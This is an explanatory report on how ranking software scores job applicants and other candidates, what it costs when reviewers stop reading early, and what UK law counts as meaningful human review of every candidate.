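# Human review of ranked candidates: rankings as suggestions and access to every candidate

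## How ranking systems work and where people review them

A ranking system is software that scores each candidate and orders them by score. A person, the reviewer, then looks at the ranked candidates and decides what happens to them. Research teams use such systems to sort papers for literature reviews, hospitals to sort scans, and public agencies to sort cases. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where the candidates are job applicants.

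Employers buy ranking systems mainly because they receive so many applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 for its 2024 internship, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane*. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 26,000 hours to read them. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a more ordinary case, a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Employers tend to use the software before an applicant has dealt with any person, so a reviewer who opens a file usually finds a score already attached.

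### From a file to a score

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes the CV Priority Sorter, a tool that a Dutch national platform for academic vacancies offers to hiring committees. The software extracts the text of every CV and removes names, addresses, birth dates and contact details. It splits the text into pieces of 500 characters, at most sixteen per CV, and a language model turns each piece into a list of 384 numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a passage about teaching statistics should get a vector close to that of a passage about lecturing on probability. The software averages these vectors into one for the whole CV and makes another from the job posting.

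The tool then compares the two vectors using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way. It subtracts 0.25 from the cosine and divides by 0.5, treating any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. A CV with a cosine of 0.55 gets 0.6. The tool blends in a measure of matching keywords, converts the result to a score between 0 and 100, and sorts the CVs from highest to lowest.

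That first order depends only on the posting. Once a committee member has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, the tool fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns a CV's vector into a probability that this committee would call it relevant. After each new mark, the tool refits the formula and re-sorts the list in less than a second. The same CV can therefore move from position 40 to position 200 within a day.

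Eightfold, which sells matching software to employers, also starts from vectors, but its *AI-powered talent matching* describes a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job, including data on who advanced and who got hired. The software rates candidates from 0 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. The rating depends partly on "hireability", a prediction of whether someone with the candidate's career history would next join a company like the one hiring. That may well be useful to a recruiter, but it doesn't measure whether the candidate can do the work. Zhao and Wei (2026) criticize this kind of bundling in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, because a single "match score" can stand for qualification, willingness or the chance of a reply, which makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell.

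Many scores are also coarse. A scale from 0 to 5 in half steps has eleven values, so 1,000 applicants would average about 90 per value, and a ranking system has to use something other than the score to order applicants within each group. Talent Matching, a product of the recruitment software company Greenhouse, uses the date of application, so one applicant may rank above another only because of when they applied.

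### Why a score is an estimate

An employer wants to know whether a person would do the job well, and a score is only an estimate of this, with some error. No CV contains the answer, and an employer rarely learns how the people it turned down would have done. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle for outside auditors, who lack large collections of CVs with a known true ranking to test a system against.

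Some of the error is inconsistency. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International sent the same CV to ten identical adverts for a legal officer on the recruitment platform Talenteria, and the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Talenteria replied that it has since updated its models and scoring, so the spread may be different now.

Wording moves scores as well. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) covers tests on résumés rewritten so that the applicant's competence stays the same. With two older word-matching methods, the screening result flipped in about 4% and 5% of cases, and with language models it flipped much more often. (Stability is no proof of quality, of course. A method can be wrong in the same way every time.)

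The choice of model also affects who is shortlisted. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models give each of 210 résumés a score out of 100 and a verdict of "shortlist" or "reject". The score that best separated the two verdicts was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the remaining two, so an applicant with 60 points would pass the cutoff for two models and fail it for the other two. When shown pairs of résumés instead, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second.

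The scores still carry information. In the same experiments, one model gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 points. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. A twenty-point gap probably reflects a difference in qualifications, but a one-point gap, which may be all that separates position 100 from position 101, probably doesn't.

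### Four uses of the same scores

An employer can use the same scores in four different ways. The harshest is to set a cut-off, a score or position below which the software rejects people automatically. Privacy International tried this on Talenteria with a threshold of 6 out of 10, below which candidates should have gone to a folder marked "Reject". Identical legal officer CVs scored on both sides of the threshold. The sorting was also unreliable, as two technologist CVs with a score of 2.83 went into the folder while others with the same score did not. A cut-off differs from what recruiters call a kill question, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, because a person sets the rule for a kill question in advance and the software only applies it to a yes or no answer.

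A search tool can exclude candidates without explicitly rejecting them. Barcelona's public employment service fills vacancies using a search platform called TalentClue. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) traces the process through seven stages, using data from 2017 to 2022. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the service assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The platform then returns a subset of the profiles, which the analyst reads to draw up a shortlist for the employer to interview. People are involved in most of these stages, but nobody looks at the profiles that the search leaves out, and the service has no record of whose they were.

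The CV Priority Sorter prioritises candidates without removing any. It divides the CVs into three priority groups and shows a score for each CV. The committee then reads all of them, starting with the most promising.

The same tool can also flag a single candidate when a committee member's mark differs sharply from the score. The screen shows a conflict and prompts a second look, after which the member can keep or change the mark. Greenhouse labels candidates "Needs manual review" if the software could not process their résumé, or if they chose manual review where the employer allows it.

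The software often allows more than one of these uses. According to Workday's *Concept*, a documentation page for the A to D grades in its HiredScore product, recruiters can sort or filter applicants by grade. Sorting lists every applicant in order, while filtering for A and B hides the C and D applicants, who Workday says might still be a great fit.

### One thousand applicants, fifty of them suitable

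Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post, 50 of them are suitable, and the reviewers have time to read 100 files. The ranking is decent and puts 35 of the 50 in its top 100, leaving 15 among the other 900. Suppose also, optimistically, that reviewers recognise a suitable applicant whenever they open the file.

Recall is the share of all suitable candidates that the process has found. Here it is 35 out of 50, or 70%. A hundred files picked at random would contain about five suitable candidates, so with the ranking, reviewers found seven times as many for the same amount of work.

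| Use of the scores | Whom reviewers can still choose | Suitable applicants found in 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection below position 100 | The top 100, of whom 35 are suitable | 35 |
| Shortlist of 100 that hides the rest | The same 100 | 35 |
| Ordered list of everyone | All 1,000, of whom 50 are suitable | 35, if reading stops at position 100 |
| Flag on single candidates | All 1,000, of whom 50 are suitable | Depends on who gets a flag and which other files reviewers open |

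Reading a ranked list only to position 100 has the same result as a cut-off there. Anyone could scroll down to the 15 candidates below, but if nobody does, they are rejected just as if the software had deleted them.

Nobody reviews all 1,000 files because it would take too long. At five minutes a file, 100 files take 8 hours 20 minutes, and all 1,000 take over 83 hours, about two working weeks for one person. In the top 100, a reviewer finds a suitable applicant roughly every 14 minutes. Only one in 60 of the other 900 is suitable, so a reviewer opening those files at random would work about five hours to find each one.

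Real reviewers seem to behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says it frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool sorts applicants into red, amber and green priority tiers. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but concentrates on green, may read some of the amber, and glances at red before rejecting. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions because the test in UK law is whether a person had real influence over the outcome. An example in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* combines two of the four uses. The tool rejects everyone below a pass mark with a scripted email and ranks the others. Managers then interview the highest scorers and turn down the rest without considering every application.

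The *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint*, which job seekers filed in January 2026, alleges that employers that use Eightfold typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the others unseen. Eightfold disputes the claims, as Kulp (2026) reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*.

Besides lack of time, position bias and automation bias can cause a reviewer to miss the 15. Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose items near the top of a list because they are near the top. It can keep a reviewer from opening applicant number 640's file. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted recruitment tools*, written for Australian government agencies, describes recruitment teams that disregard information contradicting the AI's results.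 Even after reading a good CV, a reviewer may see a low score beside it and reject the applicant. Hiding the score might prevent this, but it would do nothing about position bias, because applicant number 640 would still be far down the list.

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the system suggested, such as interviewing the candidate ranked 640th or rejecting the one ranked 3rd. Changing a candidate's score is separate from making that decision. Greenhouse has a button for replacing an applicant's match score, but someone still has to advance or reject the applicant afterwards.

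### A suggestion, with everyone still in view

Two design ideas are meant to give the 15 a chance. The first treats the ranking as a suggestion, so a reviewer may depart from it for any candidate at any position. The second keeps every candidate visible, so a reviewer can open and choose any of the 1,000.

An organisation can treat its ranking as a suggestion without giving reviewers access to every candidate, or the reverse, though people tend to conflate the two. The Barcelona analysts may choose anyone from the profiles they are shown, but they cannot see who is missing. An employer could instead show its managers all 1,000 names and require them to interview the top 20. Greenhouse comes close to offering both. Its list includes even applicants without a score, and the company states that Talent Matching does not automatically advance or reject anyone. The same list also lets a recruiter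 select many applicants and reject them together.

Vendors and courts disagree on what counts as a suggestion. Workday, defending an age discrimination case, argued that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' likelihood of success in a role. The judge disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), citing Workday's own description of a tool that reports how well applicants' skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She reasoned that software can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone by itself. The order is preliminary and does not decide whether the tool discriminated.

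When reading time is fixed, reviewers who read more low-ranked files must read fewer high-ranked ones. If the 35 suitable applicants in the top 100 are spread evenly through it, moving ten readings from there to random files among the other 900 loses three or four suitable applicants and gains, on average, a sixth of one. Random browsing is therefore a poor way to find the 15 suitable applicants among those 900. Reviewers need either a better reason to open a particular low-scoring file or more hours.

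## Deciding whether the ranking orders the pile or cuts it

Before asking for more reading hours, an organisation has to decide whether its ranking is a cut-off, which leaves the lowest-ranked candidates unread, or a reading order, which only puts them last.

The main argument for a cut-off is workload. Google received more than 3 million applications for about 20,000 roles in 2024, according to Stanford University (2026). At five minutes each, they would take 250,000 hours to read, the full-time work of roughly 140 people for a year. But this averages out at 150 applications, or twelve and a half hours of reading, for each person hired. Some employers would consider that time well spent on choosing a colleague who may stay for years.

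An employer can also write down a cut-off, apply it to everyone and test its effects. That is much harder when a manager gets tired and stops reading around position 180.

A cut-off turns scoring errors into rejections, and nobody learns of the errors because nobody opens the rejected files. Privacy International got scores on both sides of a threshold from copies of a single CV. An employer with one post and 50 suitable applicants can miss 15 of them and still hire well, but each of the 15 has lost a chance at a job, and may lose the next one in the same way if other employers use the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that systems from the same few vendors can reject the same applicants repeatedly (Smith, 2026, interviewed the researchers). If employers' errors were independent, a good applicant would probably get through somewhere.

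Ranking errors do less harm when the ranking is used to prioritise candidates than when it is used to exclude them. A suitable candidate with a bad score is read late instead of never. This helps only if the reading happens and the delay does no harm, and either condition can fail.

### The CV Priority Sorter

The CV Priority Sorter, the Dutch tool that re-sorts the pile as a committee marks CVs, is close to pure prioritisation because it never filters anyone out. The first few marks are weak evidence, so until there are 20, the tool averages the new model's probability with the original similarity score. It does the same whenever one kind of mark, such as "relevant", makes up less than a fifth of the total.

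The tool also doesn't learn from past hires. Each committee's model starts from scratch, and the software deletes it after 60 idle minutes or 8 hours. This keeps an employer's old habits out of the ranking, but the model will still pick up the current committee's preferences, good or bad.

Mohammadi and colleagues, two of whom work for the platform that runs the tool, audited it. They had a language model write 300 CVs for a real assistant professor vacancy in computer science, 75 in each of four quality tiers, and counted the 150 CVs in the top two tiers as relevant. An operator then uploaded the CVs and entered marks that matched the known tiers, as an error-free committee would.

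They mainly measured reading depth, the share of the pile that someone must read, in the given order, to reach a stated recall. For a recall of 95%, they found the following:

| Reading order | Reading depth |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary order | 95% |
| The tool's order before any marks | 63% |
| The tool's order after training on marks | 49% |
| Best possible order | 47.5% |

In an arbitrary order, relevant CVs are spread through the whole pile, so finding 95% of them takes about 95% of the reading. A perfect order would put all 150 relevant CVs first, but the committee would still have to read 95% of them, which is 47.5% of the 300. The trained tool came very close to this, at 49%. At five minutes per CV, reading 49% of the pile takes about 12 hours and reading 95% takes almost 24.

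A committee that reads all 300 CVs, as the design intends, saves none of those 12 hours, though it reads the promising ones earlier, while its members are fresh. AcademicTransfer's own page, *The CV Priority Sorter*, nevertheless says the tool saves time because the ordering helps people scan résumés faster. That may well be true, but it also means that some CVs get less attention, most likely those near the bottom.

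### Faults the audit found

The first fault was in the test itself, because the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV in the top tier had 5,263 characters and the longest in any other tier had 5,243, so sorting by length alone would have picked out the 75 best CVs. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore stopped relying on measures of quality at the top of the list. They kept reading depth because sorting by length worked badly further down. Some relevant CVs were short, and a committee reading the longest CVs first would have had to read 64% of the pile to reach the last of them.

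They also generated a second pool, asking for 700 to 800 words in every CV. After 24 randomly chosen marks, the tool's reading depth on part of this pool was 48.2%, so the main result held up. Rankings made before any marks were worse than on the first pool. The reading depth for an offline copy of the tool, which leaves out keyword matching, rose from 65% to 72%, so CV length had probably been helping it. The new pool also had a different giveaway, the publication venues named in the posting. Counting how often each CV mentioned them gave a reading depth of 47.7% without any marks. On this evidence, the tool orders such CVs well, but simply counting venue mentions does too.

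Another fault concerned the agreement score on the reviewer's screen. The tool sorts CVs into four levels, and the score shows how well these match the reviewer's own judgement, with 1 being perfect agreement. In simulations the score rose from 0.27 after 12 marks to 0.92 after 60, then fell to 0.87 after 120. The order of the CVs hardly changed after the first 24 marks, but a reviewer who saw the score fall might conclude that further marking was making the model worse. The tool sets the levels by dividing the model's probabilities at fixed points. As the model became more confident, its probabilities moved away from the middle and across those points. The share of CVs in the two middle levels fell from 96% after 24 marks to 41% after 120.

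This also matters for cut-offs, which the audit doesn't discuss. An employer that invited only the top level would have invited at most 4% of the candidates after 24 marks and around 30% after 120, even though the ranking was practically the same. A cut-off at a fixed score can therefore become stricter or looser without anyone changing it. A cut-off at a fixed position would at least let through the same number of candidates each time.

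The last fault created unnecessary work for the committee. The tool has a button that suggests which CV to mark next, and it originally picked the one the model was most uncertain about. This standard method, called uncertainty sampling, is meant to get the most information from each mark. But in hiring, the person who marks a CV has to read it, and most of the CVs the model was uncertain about were irrelevant.

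Reaching 95% recall means finding 143 of the 150 relevant CVs. After marking 120 suggested CVs, the committee had found only 22. Even if a perfect ranking then listed only relevant CVs, the committee would have to read another 121, for a total of 241 of the 300, or 80% of the pile. The simulated figure was 82%. When the committee instead marked 120 CVs at random, it found 60 relevant ones and needed 83 more, so it could at best finish after 203. With no marks, it would have needed to read 65% of the pile, or about 196 CVs. Marking 120 suggested CVs was therefore worse than marking none. Marking 120 at random was also slightly worse than marking none, which is why a committee should mark a couple of dozen CVs and then just read.

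Uncertainty sampling's one advantage was that it never missed a relevant CV in the simulations, while random marking missed 3 to 4% of relevant CVs. The platform still changed the button, which now suggests CVs from across the range of scores.

A larger model would have helped mainly at the start. Mohammadi and colleagues tried three replacements for the component that reads the CVs. Before any marks, these cut the reading depth from 65% to between 56% and 58%. After 24 marks, the one they tested further was less than two percentage points ahead of the original. Two of the three would have sent every CV to an outside company, while the third ran on a laptop and scored the whole pool in 76 seconds.

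All of these figures come from synthetic CVs for one vacancy, in a field where committees can count publications. Half of the pool was relevant, a higher share than most employers will see. In a version with 10% relevant, reaching 95% recall took far less reading, at 16% of the pile, but this was 1.63 times the best possible depth, compared with 1.06 times before. No person took part, so the audit is good evidence about the ranking but almost none about the review. It didn't test whether committee members would agree on who is relevant, whether they would follow the order, or how carefully they would read the 250th CV.

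### When people stop early

The design is older than its use in hiring. In a lawsuit, one side may have to give the other all the relevant documents in a huge archive. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read from the top until they want to stop. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) traces today's stopping rules to this setting. A recall target suits it well because the other side may want statistical assurance that the lawyers have found a certain share of the relevant documents.

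Medical researchers took up the same approach for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question. Usually two people read every title and abstract that a database search returns, often thousands, and discard most of them. Screening software learns from each decision and re-sorts the unread ones. According to AcademicTransfer, one such program, ASReview, was the starting point for the CV Priority Sorter.

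The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also has such a tool. According to NICE's *Priority Screening Algorithm*, the software ranks papers and people make every decision. A second person also screens 10% of the papers without seeing the first person's decisions. Staff don't use the tool much, partly because putting all the relevant papers first leaves a long run of irrelevant ones at the end, which makes the work feel longer. Managers asked to read 900 weak applications in descending order are likely to have the same complaint.

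Ordering papers has some value even when people read them all. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, point out that colleagues can start on the full text of promising papers while screening continues. The big savings, however, come only from stopping early. Callaghan and colleagues describe a stopping rule as the point where people no longer read the records and the machine's predictions exclude them. From then on the ranking is a cut-off, though unlike an ordinary cut-off, reviewers choose its position during the reading, using what they have found so far.

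The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant records, often 50. In the earlier example, 15 of the 50 suitable applicants are among the 900 ranked below position 100. If those 15 are scattered at random, there is about a 42% chance that the next 50 files contain none of them, and the reviewers would stop without reading any of the 15.

Tests on real reviews support this. Callaghan and colleagues cite an evaluation that tested the rule 100 times on each of several datasets, and the worst 5% of tests found 53% or less of the relevant records. The most common saving was zero, because the run of 50 never came before the pile ended. The rule can therefore stop far too early on one pile and never stop on another, and the user can't know in advance which will happen.

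Swab (2026) compared three rules for when to stop reading on ten completed reviews, with a narrower and a broader database search for each. With the broader searches, stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row reached 95% recall in only one review. The second rule, a modified version of the SAFE procedure, also requires people to have read at least 10% of the records and at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant. It reached 95% in seven of the ten reviews. The third rule, reading half of the pile, always reached 95%. The hardest case was a review about training in emergency department flow, where the broader search returned 4,753 records, 40 of them relevant.

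| Stopping rule | Records read | Relevant records found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 188 | 18 | 45% |
| Modified SAFE procedure | 507 | 31 | 77% |
| Half of the pile | 2,377 | 39 | 98% |
| Ideal stop for 95% recall, known only afterwards | 1,107 | 38 | 95% |

These are averages over ten simulated runs. The two rules that required less reading stopped well short of the ideal point, and the safe one required more than twice as much reading as necessary. Half of the pile is also an arbitrary amount. Reading that much worked for these ten reviews because the ranking was good enough, but it would fail with a poor ranking.

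Reviewers can also start by estimating how many relevant records there are. *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, guidance from the EPPI Centre, a research unit at University College London, gives an example in which people screen 500 random records out of 5,000 and find 20 relevant ones. They can then expect about 200 in total, and read in ranked order until they get near that number. The guidance calls this the most rigorous of its three methods, but warns that none is guaranteed. An estimate based on only 20 relevant records is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 115 to 285, so someone who stopped at 200 might have found every relevant record or only 70% of them.

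A third kind of rule states its own uncertainty. One option in the screening tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) is a test based on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the odds of drawing certain items from a finite pile without putting any back. The applicants can show how it works. The reviewers have read 100 files and found 35 suitable people, and they want to be 95% confident of having 95% recall. If they have not reached it, at least two suitable people must remain, since 35 out of 37 is just under 95%. Suppose that they now read *n* of the other 900 files at random and find nobody. The chance of missing both people is

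(900 − *n*)(899 − *n*) / (900 × 899),

and this falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 699. So they would have to read 699 more files without finding anyone before they could make the claim. To claim 70% recall with the same confidence, they would need about 150. (With 15 people really left, they would find some on the way and have to redo the sum.)

A reliable stopping rule will tend to stop late. *Don't Stop Me Now, \`Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* evaluated 15 stopping methods on 81 real datasets. Only one reliably met its recall target, and it stopped conservatively. Almost all the others either missed relevant records or saved much less work than they could have.

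Practice is looser than this research suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read, and 57 of them didn't state the stopping rule. Swab notes that in July 2025 the handbook of Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, still did not recommend automatic exclusion. If even researchers who publish their methods leave out the stopping point, hiring managers are unlikely to record the last position they read and why they stopped there unless someone asks them to, though doing so would take very little effort.

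### What a missed candidate costs

High recall isn't always worth the extra reading. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tried a rule for reviews of medical test accuracy that stops once the estimate of a test's accuracy is clearly above or below a threshold. For false positive rates, the rule left 85% of the documents unread and found only 31% of the relevant studies. It still led to the same conclusion as the full evidence in 97% of cases, because after a few good studies the rest rarely change the answer.

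In their other paper, Fletcher and Stevenson explicitly weigh the value of reading on against its cost. They consider an adviser who is helping a client decide whether to file a patent and reads older documents to see whether the invention is new. A single document can settle the matter. The adviser works out how much perfect knowledge would improve the decision, multiplies this by the chance that the next document contains the answer, and reads on only if the result is more than the cost of reading.

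Suppose a wrong decision is £10,000 worse than the right one, and the adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that a damaging document exists. Knowing for certain whether it exists would be worth £5,000. If the next document has a 1% chance of being the damaging one, reading it is worth at most £50, so the adviser should read it if doing so costs £5. After many fruitless documents, the adviser might put the chance that a damaging one exists at only 5%. Certainty is then worth £500. If the chance that the next document is the damaging one has fallen to 0.1%, reading it is worth at most 50 pence, so the adviser should stop.

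In their experiments on patent searches and medical reviews, such rules generally gave better results than recall targets when both reading costs and the consequences of the decision were counted, though the results depend on the prices used.

Filling a single post is similar to the patent search because one suitable person is enough. By its own reckoning, an employer could be quite rational to stop at the first good candidate and leave hundreds of files unopened. But unlike an overlooked study, an overlooked applicant loses out when a reviewer stops early. The employer weighs only the losses it chooses to count and any that the law imposes. The UK regulator, for example, views rejecting people unread as an automated decision.

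This is the best argument for keeping everyone in the pile in hiring, even where research on documents would favour stopping. But it is an argument about fairness to applicants, and it does not reduce the reading time. An employer that accepts it has to find the hours, attract fewer applications, or ask clear yes-or-no questions at the start so that fewer files need a full reading. An employer that can't do any of these will end up with a cut-off in practice, and would do better to choose and record its position than to stop wherever reviewers get tired. It can also read a random sample from below that point to estimate how many suitable applicants the cut-off misses.

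### Waiting at the bottom of the list

Even when people read everything, the order determines who waits. In radiology, for example, triage software looks for urgent findings, such as bleeding in the brain, and alerts a doctor or moves the scan up the list. The US regulation for this software (21 CFR 892.2080) describes products that do not remove cases from the reading queue. Every scan still gets the usual reading by default, whether or not the software flags it. In this report's terms, the rule permits prioritisation but not a cut-off.

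An unflagged scan may still wait longer than it otherwise would. Suppose that 20 scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and the software flags four. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the average wait before a reading starts is 95 minutes. If the flagged scans go first, they wait 15 minutes on average and the other 16 wait 115. The average over all 20 is still 95 minutes because the radiologist works no faster, so saving each flagged patient an average of 80 minutes adds an average of 20 minutes to every other patient's wait.

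That is worthwhile if the four are the urgent ones. If the software missed a fifth urgent case, that patient now waits 20 minutes longer on average, and longer still if newly flagged scans keep going to the front. A department can limit this delay by setting a maximum wait, after which any scan moves up whether or not it was flagged.

In hiring, delay does little harm when a committee reads every file before it invites anyone. The applicant read last has the same chance as the one read first, except that the reader may be tired by then. Delay matters more when an employer interviews and makes offers as it goes along, because an applicant far down the ranking may get a full and fair reading only after someone else has accepted the job.

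In August 2026, Bloomberg's *Google's AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable* described a document in which Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team encouraged applicants to fill in a separate form. The team wrote that there was a "non-trivial" probability that the application system would wrongly screen out a CV or take too long to pass it on. The form ensured that a person on the team would see the application.

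A Google DeepMind spokesperson denied that the company's systems wrongly filter people out, and said that the form let résumés skip recruiter review and go straight to the team. Bloomberg had no figures on how often either problem occurs. It is also unclear from the spokesperson's account whether the team was complaining about software or about busy recruiters. The document still matters because it came from people who know AI well, were trying to hire, and preferred to read the applications themselves.

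An alternative route like this one helps only the applicants who hear of it, and the document included a request not to share it widely. An employer could give every applicant the same protection by making no offers until someone has opened every application, or by setting a deadline for someone to read each one.

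## What the law counts as human review

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the ICO's test, a reviewer must have the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome before it takes effect, and must consider whether the software got it right. A manager who opens every application but merely passes on the software's result doesn't meet this test.

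Heavy use of scores makes it harder to show that human involvement was meaningful. Fit scores are a form of profiling, in which software analyses information about a person to predict something about them, here their suitability for a job. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the matching rule for law enforcement bodies, requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

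Article 22A took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old law banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. The new one generally allows them if the organisation puts safeguards in place. An employer that fails the test is therefore not necessarily breaking the law, but it owes its applicants those safeguards and may not realise it.

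### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

Most of the employers had thought otherwise. They described their tools as decision support because hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people for the next stage by hand. A person was therefore involved in every outcome, if only by clicking a button. But the employers could not consistently show the ICO how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers focused on high scorers, so a low score often decided the outcome before anyone had looked at the applicant's answers.

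This is a regulator's reading of the law, which employers should take seriously, but it isn't a ruling against any of them. The ICO describes the work as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. It says "many" of the 30 failed the test but doesn't give a number, so the failure rate is unknown. Employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably not the most careless, so the problem may well be worse among other employers.

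In the same month, the ICO published *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of new guidance. It cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems decision support instead, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. The recruitment findings undermine that inference, since employers used the same label for processes the ICO judged to be automated.

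The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The first figure could include organisations where a manager glances at a red score before clicking "reject".

### Two managers with the same information

In the ICO's red, amber and green case, the employer had trained its manager to review every score, and the tool gave access to each candidate's answers. The ICO still held that the manager had rubber-stamped the red rejections without considering those applicants' answers.

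The ICO contrasts this with a tool that analyses answers to interview questions and ranks the candidates. A recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, including the answers, and weighs up the tool's recommendations. The recruiter can also use other material, such as CVs, before deciding whether to progress or reject each person. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

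Both employers had a ranking and let a person see every candidate, but they differed in whether that person considered each one. The recruiter could in principle follow the tool's order from top to bottom, as long as they came to agree with it by looking at the candidates.

The ICO doesn't say how long a recruiter must spend on each file. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 files would finish in under three hours, but this would surely count as the glance in the first case. Five minutes a file would surely be enough. Between the two, the employer has to judge for itself, and a short structured form needs less time than a ten-page academic CV.

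### Why the review has to reach every candidate

The law applies to decisions about individual people, and each rejection is one such decision. If a manager carefully studies only the top 100 applications, those 100 applicants have had a human decision, but the applicant ranked 640th in the same process has not. The ICO found this difference in treatment within single hiring rounds, and it expects employers to give every candidate at a given stage the same kind of consideration.

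There is a practical reason too. Reading only the high scorers can catch applicants whom the software overrated, but never those it underrated.

People also help build the scoring, for instance by choosing how much weight to give adaptability. The ICO doesn't accept this as a substitute for review. These people do their work before anyone applies, so they can't change the result for a particular applicant.

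Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that under the ICO's draft guidance a system falls outside the provisions if it merely applies a rule already set by a person, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. A question about the right to work in the UK looks similar. An employer probably could not make the same argument for "reject everyone below 60", even if a person set that cutoff, because the score comes from the software's own analysis of the applicant, and the draft treats an outcome reached through analysis as a decision.

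### What an employer owes if nobody reads the file

An employer that doesn't want to review everyone can make solely automated decisions openly. As safeguards, it must then tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and arrange for a person to step in if they ask. Inside Privacy adds that the ICO expects employers to tell candidates when they use automation and how accurate the tool is, without revealing so much that people can game it. The employer will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks.

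UK law is stricter about sensitive information. It generally prohibits solely automated decisions that use "special category" data, which includes health, ethnic origin and trade union membership. The exceptions are explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual or legal need for the decision. CVs often contain such data. An applicant may explain a career gap by an illness or list a post in a union, so an employer that feeds whole CVs into a ranking system would need to know whether the software uses these details.

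Much of this detail comes from guidance that was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation on the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) closed on 29 May, and the ICO's publication plan gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version won't change the central test, because that is in the Act, but it could change the criteria for a competent reviewer.

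Regulations in force since 12 May require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The regulator was collecting evidence for the code until 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The Information Commission replaced the ICO as regulator on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

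### Does reading everyone defeat the purpose?

The ICO says that human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". This duty seems to remove the reason for buying ranking systems, since employers buy them to avoid reading 1,000 files. The ICO acknowledges that the tools make recruitment faster and that their makers designed them to reduce human labour, but it says that trust needs fairness and consistency.

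At five minutes a file, reading all 1,000 files takes 83 hours, even if they are ranked. An employer can instead read the top 100, reject the other 900 candidates automatically, and tell them it did so. If 5% of the 900 ask for a person to look again, that adds 45 files. Reading the resulting 145 files takes about 12 hours, plus some time for notices and correspondence, so the employer still saves most of the time.

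The safeguards give each applicant a way to object, which is worth having, but they are a poor way to find the suitable people at the bottom of the ranking. In the earlier example, there were 15 suitable people among the 900 at the bottom. If those 15 are as likely to complain as anyone else, on average fewer than one of them will ask for a second look.

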